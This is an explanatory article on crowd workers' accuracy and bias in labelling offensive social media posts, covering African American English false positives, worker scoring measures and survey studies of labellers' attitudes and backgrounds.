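# How accurately crowd workers label offensive language, and the worst-case labeller as a test for labelling bias

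## How offensive-language labels are collected and how workers are scored

Offensive-language labelling means marking whether each social media post contains insults, slurs, threats or profanity. Researchers and platforms want the labels mainly to train classifiers, which are programs that learn patterns from labelled examples and then sort new posts automatically. Crowd workers (or "workers"), whom an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk pays per task, do most of the labelling.

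Some of workers' mistakes come from haste, and others from reading one group's ordinary speech as rude. The best-studied case is African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, point to two features of AAE that probably cause many of the false alarms. One is everyday use of the n-word, which many Black speakers have reclaimed, and the other is a construction in which "ass" only adds emphasis. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, give the example "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as "I saw him yesterday". A worker who does not know the construction may well label the sentence offensive.

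Labelling bias is error that systematically affects one group's posts more than others'. A classifier trained on the labels can reproduce it. The worst-case labeller is a stress test for this bias that takes each post's label from the most biased worker who labelled it. Finding that worker requires first scoring all the workers for bias.

### From a tweet to a training set

*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) divides building a detector into four steps: sampling posts, labelling them, turning the text into features a program can use, and fitting the model. Bias can enter during sampling and labelling, before the model is fitted.

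Hate speech makes up less than 3% of Twitter posts, according to a figure cited in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021), so workers given a random sample would spend nearly all their paid time on harmless posts. Many dataset builders therefore search for posts containing words from a list of slurs. This misses hate speech that uses none of the listed words and pulls in harmless posts that use one. The cost of labelling also helps explain why datasets usually have a handful of labels per post and not dozens. Rahman and colleagues spent about $5,000, or roughly 17 cents a label, to have three workers label each of 9,667 tweets.

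The most important dataset here comes from Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They searched Twitter for posts containing terms from Hatebase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. The search led to 33,458 users, whose timelines held 85.4 million tweets. From these, they randomly sampled about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term and sent them to workers on CrowdFlower, a crowd-work platform.

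A tweet quoting the rap lyric "these h\*es ain't loyal", which recurred in the data, enters the sample because one of its words is on the list. At least three workers then each label it as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. Davidson and colleagues gave workers a definition of hate speech and told them to consider context and not to treat a word as proof of hate speech, however offensive it was. Majority vote gives a tweet the label that most of its workers chose, so if two workers choose "offensive" and one chooses "neither", the tweet is labelled "offensive" and the disagreement is lost. In the training set, the tweet becomes one more example linking those words to offence.

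Majority vote needs a rule for ties. Davidson and colleagues left a tweet unlabelled if no category had a majority. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) defines majority vote for any two categories, coded 0 and 1, as giving the label 1 whenever at least half of the workers chose 1. If 1 stands for offensive, a tied post is labelled offensive. Ties mattered little in the Davidson data, since 92% of the tweets were labelled by exactly three workers, according to *HateCheck* (2020).

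The paper reports 24,802 labelled tweets. The version in common use has 24,783, of which 1,430 are labelled hate speech, 19,190 offensive and 4,163 neither. CrowdFlower's own agreement score was 92%, but workers were unanimous on only about two thirds of the tweets. A majority chose hate speech for 5% of tweets, and all the workers chose it for only 1.3%.

Scoring workers requires knowing who gave which label, but datasets have often been released with only the combined label. For this reason, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) collected new labels in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*. They had 170 Mechanical Turk workers label 1,471 of the Davidson tweets, collected about ten labels per tweet, and recorded each worker's answers under a pseudonym. They also merged hate speech and offensive language into one class, so each post is either offensive or not. The measures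 below assume the same two classes.

### How a program marks a tweet as AAE

Nearly all the work on AAE and offensive language infers a tweet's dialect with a statistical model from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). They built the model from 59.2 million tweets that carried a location in the United States. They matched each tweet to its census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged the racial and ethnic make-up of those areas for each user. The model then learned a word distribution for each of four census categories (non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian).

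The model treats each tweet as a mixture of the four distributions. The neighbourhood figures set the starting estimate, but the tweet's words can outweigh them, so a tweet from a mostly Black area can still get a low AAE score if it uses no AAE-associated words. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) describes the score as the share of the tweet's words that the model attributes to the African-American distribution.

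The model picks up real features of the dialect. Blodgett and colleagues tested 31 spellings that earlier studies had tied to AAE pronunciation, and 30 of them were at least as likely under the African-American distribution as under the rest. "Iont", for "I don't", was about 930 times as likely.

Researchers still have to turn each tweet's AAE score into a yes-or-no label. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, count a tweet as AAE if its score is at least 80%. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) also uses a looser rule, which assigns each tweet its most probable dialect. The choice of rule changes which posts count as AAE and therefore affects every group comparison. Keswani and colleagues marked around 36% of posts in the Davidson data as AAE.

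The mark is some evidence about the language but much weaker evidence about the author. Not all African Americans speak AAE, and not all AAE speakers are African American. When Sap and colleagues compared AAE scores with the race that Twitter users reported for themselves, the correlation was only 0.21. Researchers still use the model. *Data Caricatures* (2025) used it to find AAE in language models' training text, but also had three AAE speakers judge samples of what it found.

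The words that raise a tweet's AAE score can also get it labelled offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the reclaimed spelling of the n-word in about 2.25% of tweets by users whose language the model aligned with Black neighbourhoods, compared with 0.15% for white-aligned users. A keyword search for slurs will therefore collect an unrepresentative sample of AAE tweets. Xia and colleagues searched for 20 words drawn at random from Hatebase and found at least one in about 2% of tweets in a general AAE sample, compared with about 20% in hate speech datasets.

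### Four measures

Scoring a worker usually starts from a reference label, the label treated as correct. It may come from experts, a majority of workers or whoever built the dataset. L is the worker's label and R is the reference label, with 1 for offensive and 0 for non-offensive. P(L = 1 | R = 0) is the share of posts with a non-offensive reference label that the worker calls offensive.

Worker accuracy is the share of a worker's labels that match the reference labels:

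accuracy = P(L = R)

A worker's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. About 83% of the Davidson tweets are hate speech or offensive, so a worker who clicked "offensive" on every tweet without reading would score 83%.

The false positive rate isolates the harmless posts that a worker flags. For one group of posts, here AAE, it is:

FPR(AAE) = P(L = 1 | R = 0, AAE)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, use the same quantity to compare how a classifier treats two groups. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives the worker bias score:

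bias score = FPR(AAE) − FPR(other)

A positive score means that the worker flags non-offensive AAE posts more often than other non-offensive posts. Offensive posts that the worker misses do not affect the score. The score is also noisy for any one worker. Keswani and colleagues balanced their tweets across three classes and two dialects, so a worker who labelled 50 of them would see about eight non-offensive AAE posts, and one extra mistake would change that worker's AAE rate by about 12 percentage points.

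The demographic parity gap drops the reference label altogether:

parity gap = | P(L = 1 | AAE) − P(L = 1 | other) |

This is the difference between the two groups in the share of posts labelled offensive, whether or not the labels are correct. Singer and colleagues choose it because the true labels are usually unknown in crowd labelling.

### Two workers with the same accuracy

Twenty invented posts show how much the measures can differ. Six of the ten AAE posts and two of the ten non-AAE posts have the reference label "offensive". The upper rows give the number of posts that each of four workers marks as offensive.

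| | Posts | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C | Worker D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE, offensive | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| AAE, non-offensive | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other, offensive | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other, non-offensive | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Accuracy** | | 85% | 85% | 100% | 80% |
| **FPR, AAE** | | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| **FPR, other** | | 25% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| **Bias score (points)** | | 0 | +75 | 0 | −50 |
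| **Parity gap (points)** | | 30 | 70 | 40 | 0 |

Workers A and B each make three mistakes in twenty, and a platform that ranked them by accuracy could not tell them apart. A flags a quarter of the harmless posts in either group. This is what random error looks like: if A labelled another thousand posts, the mistakes would go on landing on both groups at about the same rate. All of B's mistakes land on AAE posts. If that pattern held over many more posts, it would be labelling bias. (Three mistakes could fall that way by luck.)

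When labels are combined, other workers can outvote careless ones, who tend to make mistakes on different posts. Workers who all misread the same construction will agree on the wrong label, so a vote may not correct it.

### Why a perfect worker can fail the parity test

Worker C makes no mistakes but has a parity gap of 40 points, larger than careless A's. Because C's label L always equals the reference label R, C labels 60% of AAE posts and 20% of the rest offensive, the same shares as in the reference. A perfect worker's parity gap is zero only if the reference rates are equal. Hardt and colleagues make the same objection to demographic parity in general, that it rules out the perfect predictor whenever the true outcome is correlated with group membership.

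Worker D closes the parity gap by flagging four harmless posts from the other group. As a result, D has the lowest accuracy of the four workers and a strong bias in the opposite direction. In each group, the share of posts a worker marks offensive can differ from the reference share by at most the worker's error rate in that group. So if the reference rates are 40 points apart, a worker with no parity gap must have error rates in the two groups that add up to at least 40 points. D's error rates are 0% and 40%. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a lower bound of this kind for classifiers.

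The conflict also remains when a worker has the same false positive rate in both groups and catches the same share of the offensive posts in each. The parity gap is then the difference between the reference rates, multiplied by the difference between the share of offensive posts caught and the false positive rate. For A that is 40 points × (100% − 25%), or 30 points. The gap is zero only if the reference rates match or if the worker flags harmless and offensive posts equally often, and in the second case the labels are useless. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) gives the same result for predictors. The formula also explains why A's gap is smaller than C's, since A's false positives shrink the difference between the reference rates, which C's labels reproduce in full.

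A parity gap is therefore evidence of bias only when combined with an assumption about the true rates of offensive tweets in each dialect. Sap and colleagues explicitly assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. That seems reasonable for tweets in general, but it fits poorly with the reference labels of a dataset gathered by searching for slurs. In the Davidson test data, Xia and colleagues found that 97% of the tweets marked AAE also had a toxic label, so a false positive was possible on only 49 AAE tweets. If that 97% and the 36% AAE share from Keswani and colleagues both held for the whole dataset, about 75% of the other tweets would be labelled offensive, and a worker who matched every reference label would have a parity gap of about 22 points. This figure is rough because the two studies may not have classified dialect in the same way. In the balanced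 subset that Keswani and colleagues used, the same worker's gap would be close to zero.

The 97% may partly reflect bias, because the reference labels in the Davidson data are the majority votes of earlier workers. Accuracy, the false positive rate and the bias score all depend on who set the reference labels, and whose judgement should count is disputed. If the earlier majority over-labelled AAE, a new worker with the same bias will score as accurate and unbiased, while the worker who recognised the rap lyric and chose "neither" will lose a point.

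## How much accuracy differs from worker to worker

Keswani and colleagues recruited 170 Mechanical Turk workers, who matched the reference label on 77% of tweets on average. The least accurate worker matched it on about 38% and the most accurate on 98%. Some of this spread is luck, because each worker labelled only a small sample of tweets. Luck explains little of the difference in overall accuracy between workers, but most of the difference between a worker's scores on the two dialects.

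### The 170-worker study

The survey had 50 questions, each showing one tweet and the dialect that Blodgett and colleagues' model predicted for it. Workers chose one of five options: threats or insults to a group, threats or insults to an individual, other threats or insults (to an organisation or event, for instance), profanity, or none of these. The first four count as offensive. Workers earned $4 at an hourly rate of $16, which allows about 18 seconds per tweet.

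The reference labels are the majority votes from the Davidson data, whose workers answered a different question with no separate option for profanity. Those workers could reasonably have labelled a tweet that swears without insulting anyone "neither", while a new worker could reasonably label it "profanity". The new worker's label would then count as an error even though the worker hadn't misread anything.

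About two thirds of the tweets in this balanced sample have an offensive reference label, so a worker who always chose an offensive option, without reading the tweets, would score about 67%. The average worker scored only 10 points higher, at 77%. Picking among the five options at random would score about 60%, because four of the five count as offensive. The worker who scored 38% did much worse than that, and came close to the 33% that someone would get by always choosing "none of these". That looks more like extreme leniency, or a habit of clicking the last option, than ordinary carelessness.

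Workers also agreed poorly with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.27. Even so, the majority of all responses to a tweet matched the reference label about 87% of the time.

Workers' average accuracy was almost the same for the two dialects, at 76% (±15) on AAE tweets and 78% (±14) on the others. Of the individual workers, 92 were more accurate on non-AAE tweets, by 8.5 points on average (±6.6), 75 were more accurate on AAE tweets, by 7.1 points (±5.5), and three were equally accurate on both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that most workers' accuracy differs between the dialects, but the scores would differ by chance even if each worker were equally good at labelling both.

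### How much of the spread is chance

If a worker's underlying accuracy is p, the accuracy measured on n posts will vary around p with a standard error of:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For the gap between a worker's accuracy on two groups of posts, the errors add up:

√(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

Each dialect supplies only half of a worker's posts, so the gap between a worker's scores on the two dialects has a standard error roughly twice that of the overall score. Even if no worker had a real gap, the measured gaps would average about 0.8 times that standard error, ignoring their direction.

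It is unclear how many posts each worker labelled. Keswani and colleagues describe a 50-question survey but also say that workers labelled 50 to 100 posts each. Ten labels on each of 1,471 tweets would mean about 87 posts per worker. The table shows what chance alone would produce for each of these figures, in percentage points. The last two observed values combine the published averages for the groups of 92, 75 and three workers.

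| | 50 posts | 87 posts | 100 posts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of overall accuracy | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 13 |
| Standard deviation of the dialect gap | 11.9 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Average size of the dialect gap | 9.5 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 |

The differences in overall accuracy between workers are mostly real. Chance accounts for 10% to 21% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Removing that share leaves a standard deviation of about 12 points, so some workers match the reference labels far more often than others.

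The average dialect gap is 7.7 points, only slightly more than the 7.2 points that workers with no real gap would show by chance with 87 posts each. The published gaps of 8.5 and 7.1 points look substantial partly because workers were grouped by the direction of their gap, which guarantees two groups with sizeable gaps in opposite directions.

If each worker had labelled 50 posts, chance alone would produce a wider spread than the one observed, which suggests that most workers labelled more. At 87 posts each, real differences between workers would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and at 100 posts about 5. These estimates are rough because differences in workers' overall accuracy make the true figure slightly higher and unequal workloads make it lower.

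Workers as a group may be slightly less accurate on AAE tweets than on non-AAE tweets, but probably by no more than 3 points. The average gap is about 1.5 points, with a standard error of 0.75, which is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A sign test is less sensitive because it ignores the size of each gap, and it gives only weak evidence of a difference. The workers split 92 to 75, and 167 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time.

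These accuracy gaps don't show how many workers are biased against AAE, because a worker can be biased against AAE and still label AAE tweets more accurately. Suppose a worker flags 80% of offensive tweets and 20% of harmless ones in both dialects, for an accuracy of 80%. If the worker then becomes 10 percentage points more likely to flag any AAE tweet, the bias score rises from 0 to +10. But two thirds of the AAE tweets have an offensive reference label, so most of the extra flags are correct. Accuracy on AAE rises to 83%, which would put this worker among the 75 who did better on AAE.

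The bias score is noisier still. Even with 87 posts, a worker who flagged a quarter of the harmless tweets in each dialect would have a bias score with a standard error of about 16 points, so a score of +16 from one such worker could easily be due to chance.

### Accurate workers with large parity gaps

In *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms*, Lazier, Thirmuruganathan and Anahideh (2023) argue that a worker can be both accurate and unfair. They scored workers on about 14,000 comments from a toxicity dataset released by Jigsaw, a Google unit. Most workers were highly accurate, and many had perfect scores. But workers in the 80–90% accuracy band had an average parity gap of 45 points.

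They also computed each worker's equalized odds difference, which compares error rates between the groups. In its usual form, it is the larger of two gaps: the gap in false positive rates and the gap in the share of toxic comments caught. Selected bands from their results, in percentage points, are:

| Worker accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 | 5 |
| 20–30% | 11 | 22 |
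| 40–50% | 26 | 42 |
| 60–70% | 34 | 53 |
| 80–90% | 45 | 43 |
| 90–100% | 32 | 22 |

The reference labels mark a larger share of comments as toxic in one group than in the other, and this difference can explain the whole 45-point parity gap. The majority vote on the same comments has a parity gap of 61 points but an equalized odds difference of only 1.6 points. Its error rates are nearly identical in the two groups, so almost all of its parity gap must come from the reference labels. Their toxic shares must therefore differ by at least 59 points, and a worker who matched every reference label would have a parity gap of that size.

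Lazier and colleagues do not name the two groups they compare, but the difference and ratio they report for the majority vote imply that it marks about 66% of one group's comments as toxic and 5% of the other's. A gap that large would be surprising between, say, comments about women and comments about men, so the grouping itself may be closely tied to toxicity.

Unequal reference rates also explain why the parity gap mostly grows with accuracy. Lazier and colleagues found the opposite trend in a second dataset, where workers predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The majority vote there had a gap of only 17 points, and the workers' gaps fell from 62 points in the 30–40% accuracy band to 36 points in the 80–90% band.

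The equalized odds difference of 43 points is harder to explain away because unequal reference rates do not directly create it, though short records could. An unbiased worker who is right 85% of the time on every kind of comment would have an expected difference of about 24 points after labelling five toxic and five harmless comments from each group. With two of each, it would be about 36 points. The measure is the larger of two noisy gaps and is never negative, so chance can only raise an unbiased worker's score above zero.

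Lazier and colleagues do not give the number of labels per worker, but many workers' records seem to have been short or lopsided. Some workers had an accuracy below 10%, which is very hard to reach when choosing between two labels over a long and varied set of comments. The shortage of labels is worse for groups with few comments marked toxic in the reference labels. If 5% of a group's comments are toxic, a worker who labels 40 of them will see about two toxic ones, and missing one lowers the share caught by 50 percentage points. Some workers are surely accurate but biased, though these averages cannot show how many.

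### Strict and lenient workers

Workers can also differ in how readily they label posts abusive, whoever wrote them. Wich, Widmer and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Annotator Bias in Abusive Language Datasets*, give each worker two scores. The pessimistic score is the worker's false positive rate. The optimistic score is the share of abusive posts that the worker marks as neutral. Two workers can have the same accuracy even if one has a high pessimistic score and a low optimistic score and the other has the reverse.

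Wich and colleagues applied the scores to four datasets, one of which came from ordinary crowd work. In that dataset, 4,053 workers labelled 115,864 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for personal attacks. On average, these workers marked 8% of neutral comments as attacks and missed 22% of the attacks. Wich and colleagues called a worker strict if the pessimistic score was at least three times the optimistic score, and lenient if the reverse held. By this definition, 1,312 workers were strict, 1,708 were lenient, and about 1,030 were in between.

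Some of these workers will be in the wrong group by chance. To check whether the groups held coherent views, Wich and colleagues trained a classifier on each group's majority labels and tested it on every group's labels. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of abusive comments found. The lenient group's classifier scored 87.5 on its own group's labels and 64.3 on the strict group's. The strict group's classifier scored 80.2 on its own group's labels and 71.0 on the lenient group's. If the groups differed only by random mistakes, the classifiers would not be expected to do so much better on their own group's labels. However, some difference is expected because the groups were chosen for making opposite kinds of error.

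Small teams given instructions can differ just as much. In a dataset of Reddit posts containing slurs, five of the 20 labellers marked between 20% and 60% of the non-derogatory posts as derogatory, and one outlier marked even more.

A fair comparison of strictness has to allow for the posts each worker happened to receive. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, do this with a statistical model that estimates posts and workers together. They had 11,143 Mechanical Turk workers answer ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. The model is:

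log odds of choosing the next more hateful answer = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − leniency of the worker − threshold for that answer

Kennedy and colleagues call the worker term "severity", although a higher value means the worker flags less. Each worker rated 26 comments, six of which came from a shared reference set. These shared comments let the model distinguish a strict worker from one who received unusually hateful comments.

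The estimated reliability of the worker term was 94%, meaning that 94% of the variance in measured scores reflects real differences and about 6% is due to chance. Each worker answered ten questions per comment, or about 260 in all, which helps explain how 26 comments could be enough. Kennedy and colleagues had also removed workers whose answers looked unreliable. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) later placed nine language models on the same scale and found that all of them flagged comments more readily than the median worker.

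By this measure, overall accuracy in the 170-worker study has a reliability of roughly 80–90%, compared with between zero and about 25% for the dialect gap. If the true standard deviation of the gap is 4 to 5 points, a platform would need each worker to label roughly 1,100 to 1,900 posts to measure the gap with 80% reliability. At the study's rate of 8 cents a tweet, that would cost about $90 to $150 per worker.

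### Six workers with long records

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) has records of nearly that length. Six workers from the platform Prolific each gave about 1,350 labels, marking whether German TikTok comments were hostile towards immigrants. In a pilot, all six labelled the same 200 comments. The main round used other comments, some of which only one worker saw. The table gives the percentage of comments that each worker marked as hostile, with workers numbered as in the study.

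| Worker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 34.0 | 26.5 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 18.5 | 15.5 |
| Main round | 37.0 | 28.7 | 21.6 | 16.5 | 16.3 | 17.0 |

In the pilot, worker 1 flagged more than twice as many comments as worker 8. Both labelled the same comments, so the difference must come from the workers. Worker 1 was still the strictest in the main round, but worker 4 went from second strictest to nearly the most lenient. Worker 4's flagging rate fell by 13.5 points, about four times what sampling error would normally produce, while the rates of four of the other five workers changed by 3 points or less. Strictness is fairly stable for most of these workers, but a worker's score from an early batch may not hold for a later one.

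Strictness also depended on the subject. On comments about the welfare state and economic competition, worker 1 marked 65% as hostile, while the others marked between 18% and 33%. On comments cheering for the far-right party AfD, worker 1 marked 6%, in line with the rest. Each worker probably saw around 80 of the welfare comments, so the sampling error of about 5 points is too small to explain the gap between worker 1 and the others on that subject.

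This is a problem for any single strictness score, including the worker term in Kennedy and colleagues' model, which assumes that a worker is equally lenient about every comment. It can also turn strictness into labelling bias. If one group's posts are more often about the subjects on which a worker is strict, that worker will flag the group's harmless posts more often, even if the worker has no view about the group.

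### What filtering removes

Dataset builders often remove poor workers before anyone studies how much accuracy varies. Hakimi and colleagues recruited eight workers, two of whom failed the qualification round. One failed too many attention checks, which are questions that tell the worker which answer to select. The other passed the checks but agreed too little with everyone else about which comments were hostile. Removing workers for disagreeing makes the remaining workers look more alike, whether or not the removed workers were wrong.

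Removing suspected spammers raised the measured disagreement between workers in a 2018 study by Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues, *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations*. The study covered 4,301 workers who had rated 159,686 Wikipedia comments for toxicity, with ten ratings per comment. Most of the suspected spammers gave the same non-toxic rating every time. Most comments were non-toxic, so these workers agreed with the majority very often. A platform that kept the workers with the highest agreement would have kept many of the suspected spammers.

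After 50 suspected spammers were removed, only 0.09% of workers, or about four people, always agreed with the majority. Balayn and colleagues take this to mean that the majority label does not represent most individuals' opinions. However, the average worker rated about 370 comments, and someone who agreed with the majority 98% of the time would have about a 0.06% chance of agreeing on all 370. Almost nobody would have a perfect record even if all workers agreed with the majority that often, so the result is weak evidence of how widely workers differ.

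Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, used a stricter filter. They tested Mechanical Turk workers on tweets that three expert linguists had all labelled the same way, and discarded every label from workers who scored below 70%. If accuracy in the 170-worker study followed a bell curve, about 30% of those workers would fall below 70%, although the comparison is loose because tweets on which experts agree are probably easier to label.

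Workers still disagreed often after the filter. Five workers labelled each of the 10,753 remaining tweets, and they were unanimous on about 42% and split three to two on about 28%. If every worker were equally likely to err on every tweet, 42% unanimity would imply three-to-two splits on only about 18%. The extra splits suggest that some tweets are much harder to agree on than others. Leonardelli and colleagues found that many of these, such as rhetorical questions and angry remarks with no clear target, were ambiguous without more context. A worker who happens to receive more of them will look less accurate than an equally careful worker who receives fewer.

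## What surveys show about workers' beliefs and backgrounds

Some workers are consistently stricter or less accurate than others, and their beliefs and backgrounds might explain why. Several research teams have asked workers about their politics, personality, prejudices and demographics, and found many links between the answers and the workers' labels, some strong. But most of these studies tested traits one at a time, and several treated every label as independent evidence even when one worker gave dozens.

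### Misogynistic tweets

Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, had 109 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States label tweets sent to seven public figures. Two of the researchers and a legal expert set the reference labels, judging 50 of the 140 tweets hateful. In the first round, each worker marked about 14 tweets as hate speech or not. In the second, they each sorted another 14 into five kinds of hate speech or "not hate speech". The workers then answered questionnaires on personality, morality and sexism, and reported their politics.

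Left-leaning workers were the most accurate in both rounds. However, workers could score well just by flagging little, because about 64% of the tweets they saw were harmless. A worker who always chose "not hate speech" would have matched the average accuracy in the first round and beaten it by six points in the second. The last two rows of the table show how each group treated harmless and hateful tweets. They are calculated from the published accuracy and flagging rates, assuming both groups saw the same mix of tweets. All figures are percentages.

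| | Left, round 1 | Right, round 1 | Left, round 2 | Right, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70 | 63 | 69 | 54 |
| Tweets marked hateful | 29 | 42 | 45 | 68 |
| False positive rate | 17 | 33 | 32 | 61 |
| Hateful tweets caught | 49 | 56 | 70 | 81 |

Right-leaning workers flagged more of both the hateful and the harmless tweets. In the second round, their flagging rate was 11 percentage points higher for hateful tweets and 29 points higher for harmless ones, so they were also worse at telling the two apart.

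Some questionnaire scores correlated strongly with accuracy over both rounds. Workers who scored higher on moral integrity (wanting one's actions to match one's principles) tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. So did workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism, which includes the belief that women need protection (−0.47). Workers who scored high on either measure also tended to flag more tweets. Hostile sexism had almost no relationship with how much workers flagged (0.13), although one might expect workers who are hostile to women to excuse misogyny.

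Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that workers with strong values struggle to set them aside and follow the experts' standard. But moral self, another scale in the same questionnaire, correlated positively with accuracy (0.38), and it measures how closely people identify with moral values. Careless clicking could explain part of the pattern. Someone who chose at random among the second round's six options would flag 83% of tweets, and someone who also answered the questionnaire at random would score near the middle of every scale. Attentive workers would then score higher on accuracy and, if they tend to rate themselves as conscientious, on conscientiousness too. Conscientiousness did predict accuracy better in the second round (0.38) than in the first (0.18).

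The correlations may also shrink if the study is repeated. With 14 tweets per worker, chance alone would give first-round accuracy a standard deviation of about 13 points, and the observed figure was about 14. A score that noisy can hardly correlate with anything more strongly than 0.5, so the correlation of −0.48 with moral integrity is close to the limit. The analysis also doesn't control for several traits at once, so benevolent sexism may predict accuracy only because it is correlated with workers' politics.

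Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine other workers, who shared their screens and talked through their choices. All nine did the work mainly for money, and several followed the instructions over their own opinions because they feared losing pay. Several valued free speech highly and wanted to see clear hatred or a threat before flagging a tweet, while another preferred to flag tweets when in doubt. One said that a bad mood could change an answer. Another, who rarely used social media, looked up unfamiliar terms on the slang website Urban Dictionary. Workers can differ in how readily they flag a tweet and in whether they understand its words, but nine interviews are too few to show how common either difference is.

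### Anti-Black posts, AAE posts and vulgar posts

A single accuracy score would not show whether a worker is lenient about racism but strict about swearing, so *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) studied three kinds of post separately. In its first study, 641 Mechanical Turk workers rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (AAE) and five contained swearing, with no overlap. About 85% of the workers were white and 13% were Black, while 59% were liberal and 29% were conservative.

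The workers also answered questions on seven attitudes. For the racist beliefs scale, for example, they said whether they agreed that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States. The table gives selected correlations with offensiveness ratings, with a dash where the correlation was not statistically significant.

| Worker trait | Anti-Black posts | AAE posts | Vulgar posts |
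|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | – | – |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.45 | – | – |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | – | 0.25 |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | – | 0.11 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | – | 0.17 |

Racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variance (0.51 squared) in how offensive workers found the anti-Black posts, a large effect for an attitude survey. On AAE posts, these beliefs correlated significantly only with ratings of racism, and that correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variance.

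Sap and colleagues tested each trait separately, but racist beliefs and conservative politics are correlated at 0.70. The effect of each with the other held constant can be estimated from the published correlations. For offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts, the correlation with racist beliefs weakens from −0.51 to about −0.38, while the correlation with politics weakens from −0.37 to about −0.02. Conservatives' lower ratings therefore seem to come almost entirely from the beliefs that the racism scale measures. The estimate is rough, partly because the study recorded politics less finely than racist beliefs, which makes the beliefs look relatively more important.

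The second study was closer to ordinary labelling. In it, 173 workers gave 3,171 ratings of 571 posts, and this time AAE posts and anti-Black posts could also contain swearing or slurs. Workers answered one question per attitude. The coefficients below are from a model with a separate baseline for each worker, and they aren't on the same scale as the correlations above.

Conservatives found posts in African American English (AAE) more offensive (0.14) and more racist (0.21), and workers with traditional values also found them more offensive (0.14). Racist beliefs had a similar coefficient (0.13) that narrowly missed significance. On anti-Black posts, the coefficient for racist beliefs was negative (−0.13). The largest reported effect was that conservatives rated AAE posts with the reclaimed spelling of the n-word as considerably more racist (0.47).

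Sap and colleagues expected white workers to rate AAE posts as more offensive than Black workers did, but found no significant difference. The gap in the first study was 0.14 standard deviations, but because the study had only about 80 Black workers, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 0.37. That study's AAE posts also contained no swearing, so they lacked the constructions and reclaimed words that probably cause many of the false alarms.

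### The worker's group and the target's group

The target of a post may matter as well as the worker's own background. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, studied pairs of worker and target traits, such as older workers and posts about immigrants. They used 135,556 labels by 8,472 workers from the corpus that Kennedy and colleagues had built. For each pair, they compared the labels of workers with the trait and workers without it on the same posts, using two measures:

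prevalence = differing labels / all labels compared

intensity = (times the group's label was more hateful − times it was less hateful) / differing labels

Multiplying the share of labels that differ by the intensity gives the net shift. If labels differ 20% of the time and the intensity is 0.25, the group chooses the more hateful label 5 percentage points more often than the less hateful one.

Giorgi and colleagues expected workers to be more sensitive to hate against their own group, but the tendency was weak. Of the 29 traits tested, 16 showed a significant difference, with workers flagging more hate against their own group in ten cases and less in six. The intensity was mostly within 0.25 of zero. *ModelCitizens*, a 2025 study of toxicity ratings, also found that the direction depends on the target. Outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian workers did, but rated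 posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did.

Labels varied more clearly with age. Teenagers and young adults tended to choose less hateful labels, while middle-aged and older workers tended to choose more hateful ones. Giorgi and colleagues suggest this is because younger workers are more used to the harsh language of social media. That explanation is plausible but untested, and the comparison does not separate the effect of age from those of religion, education or politics.

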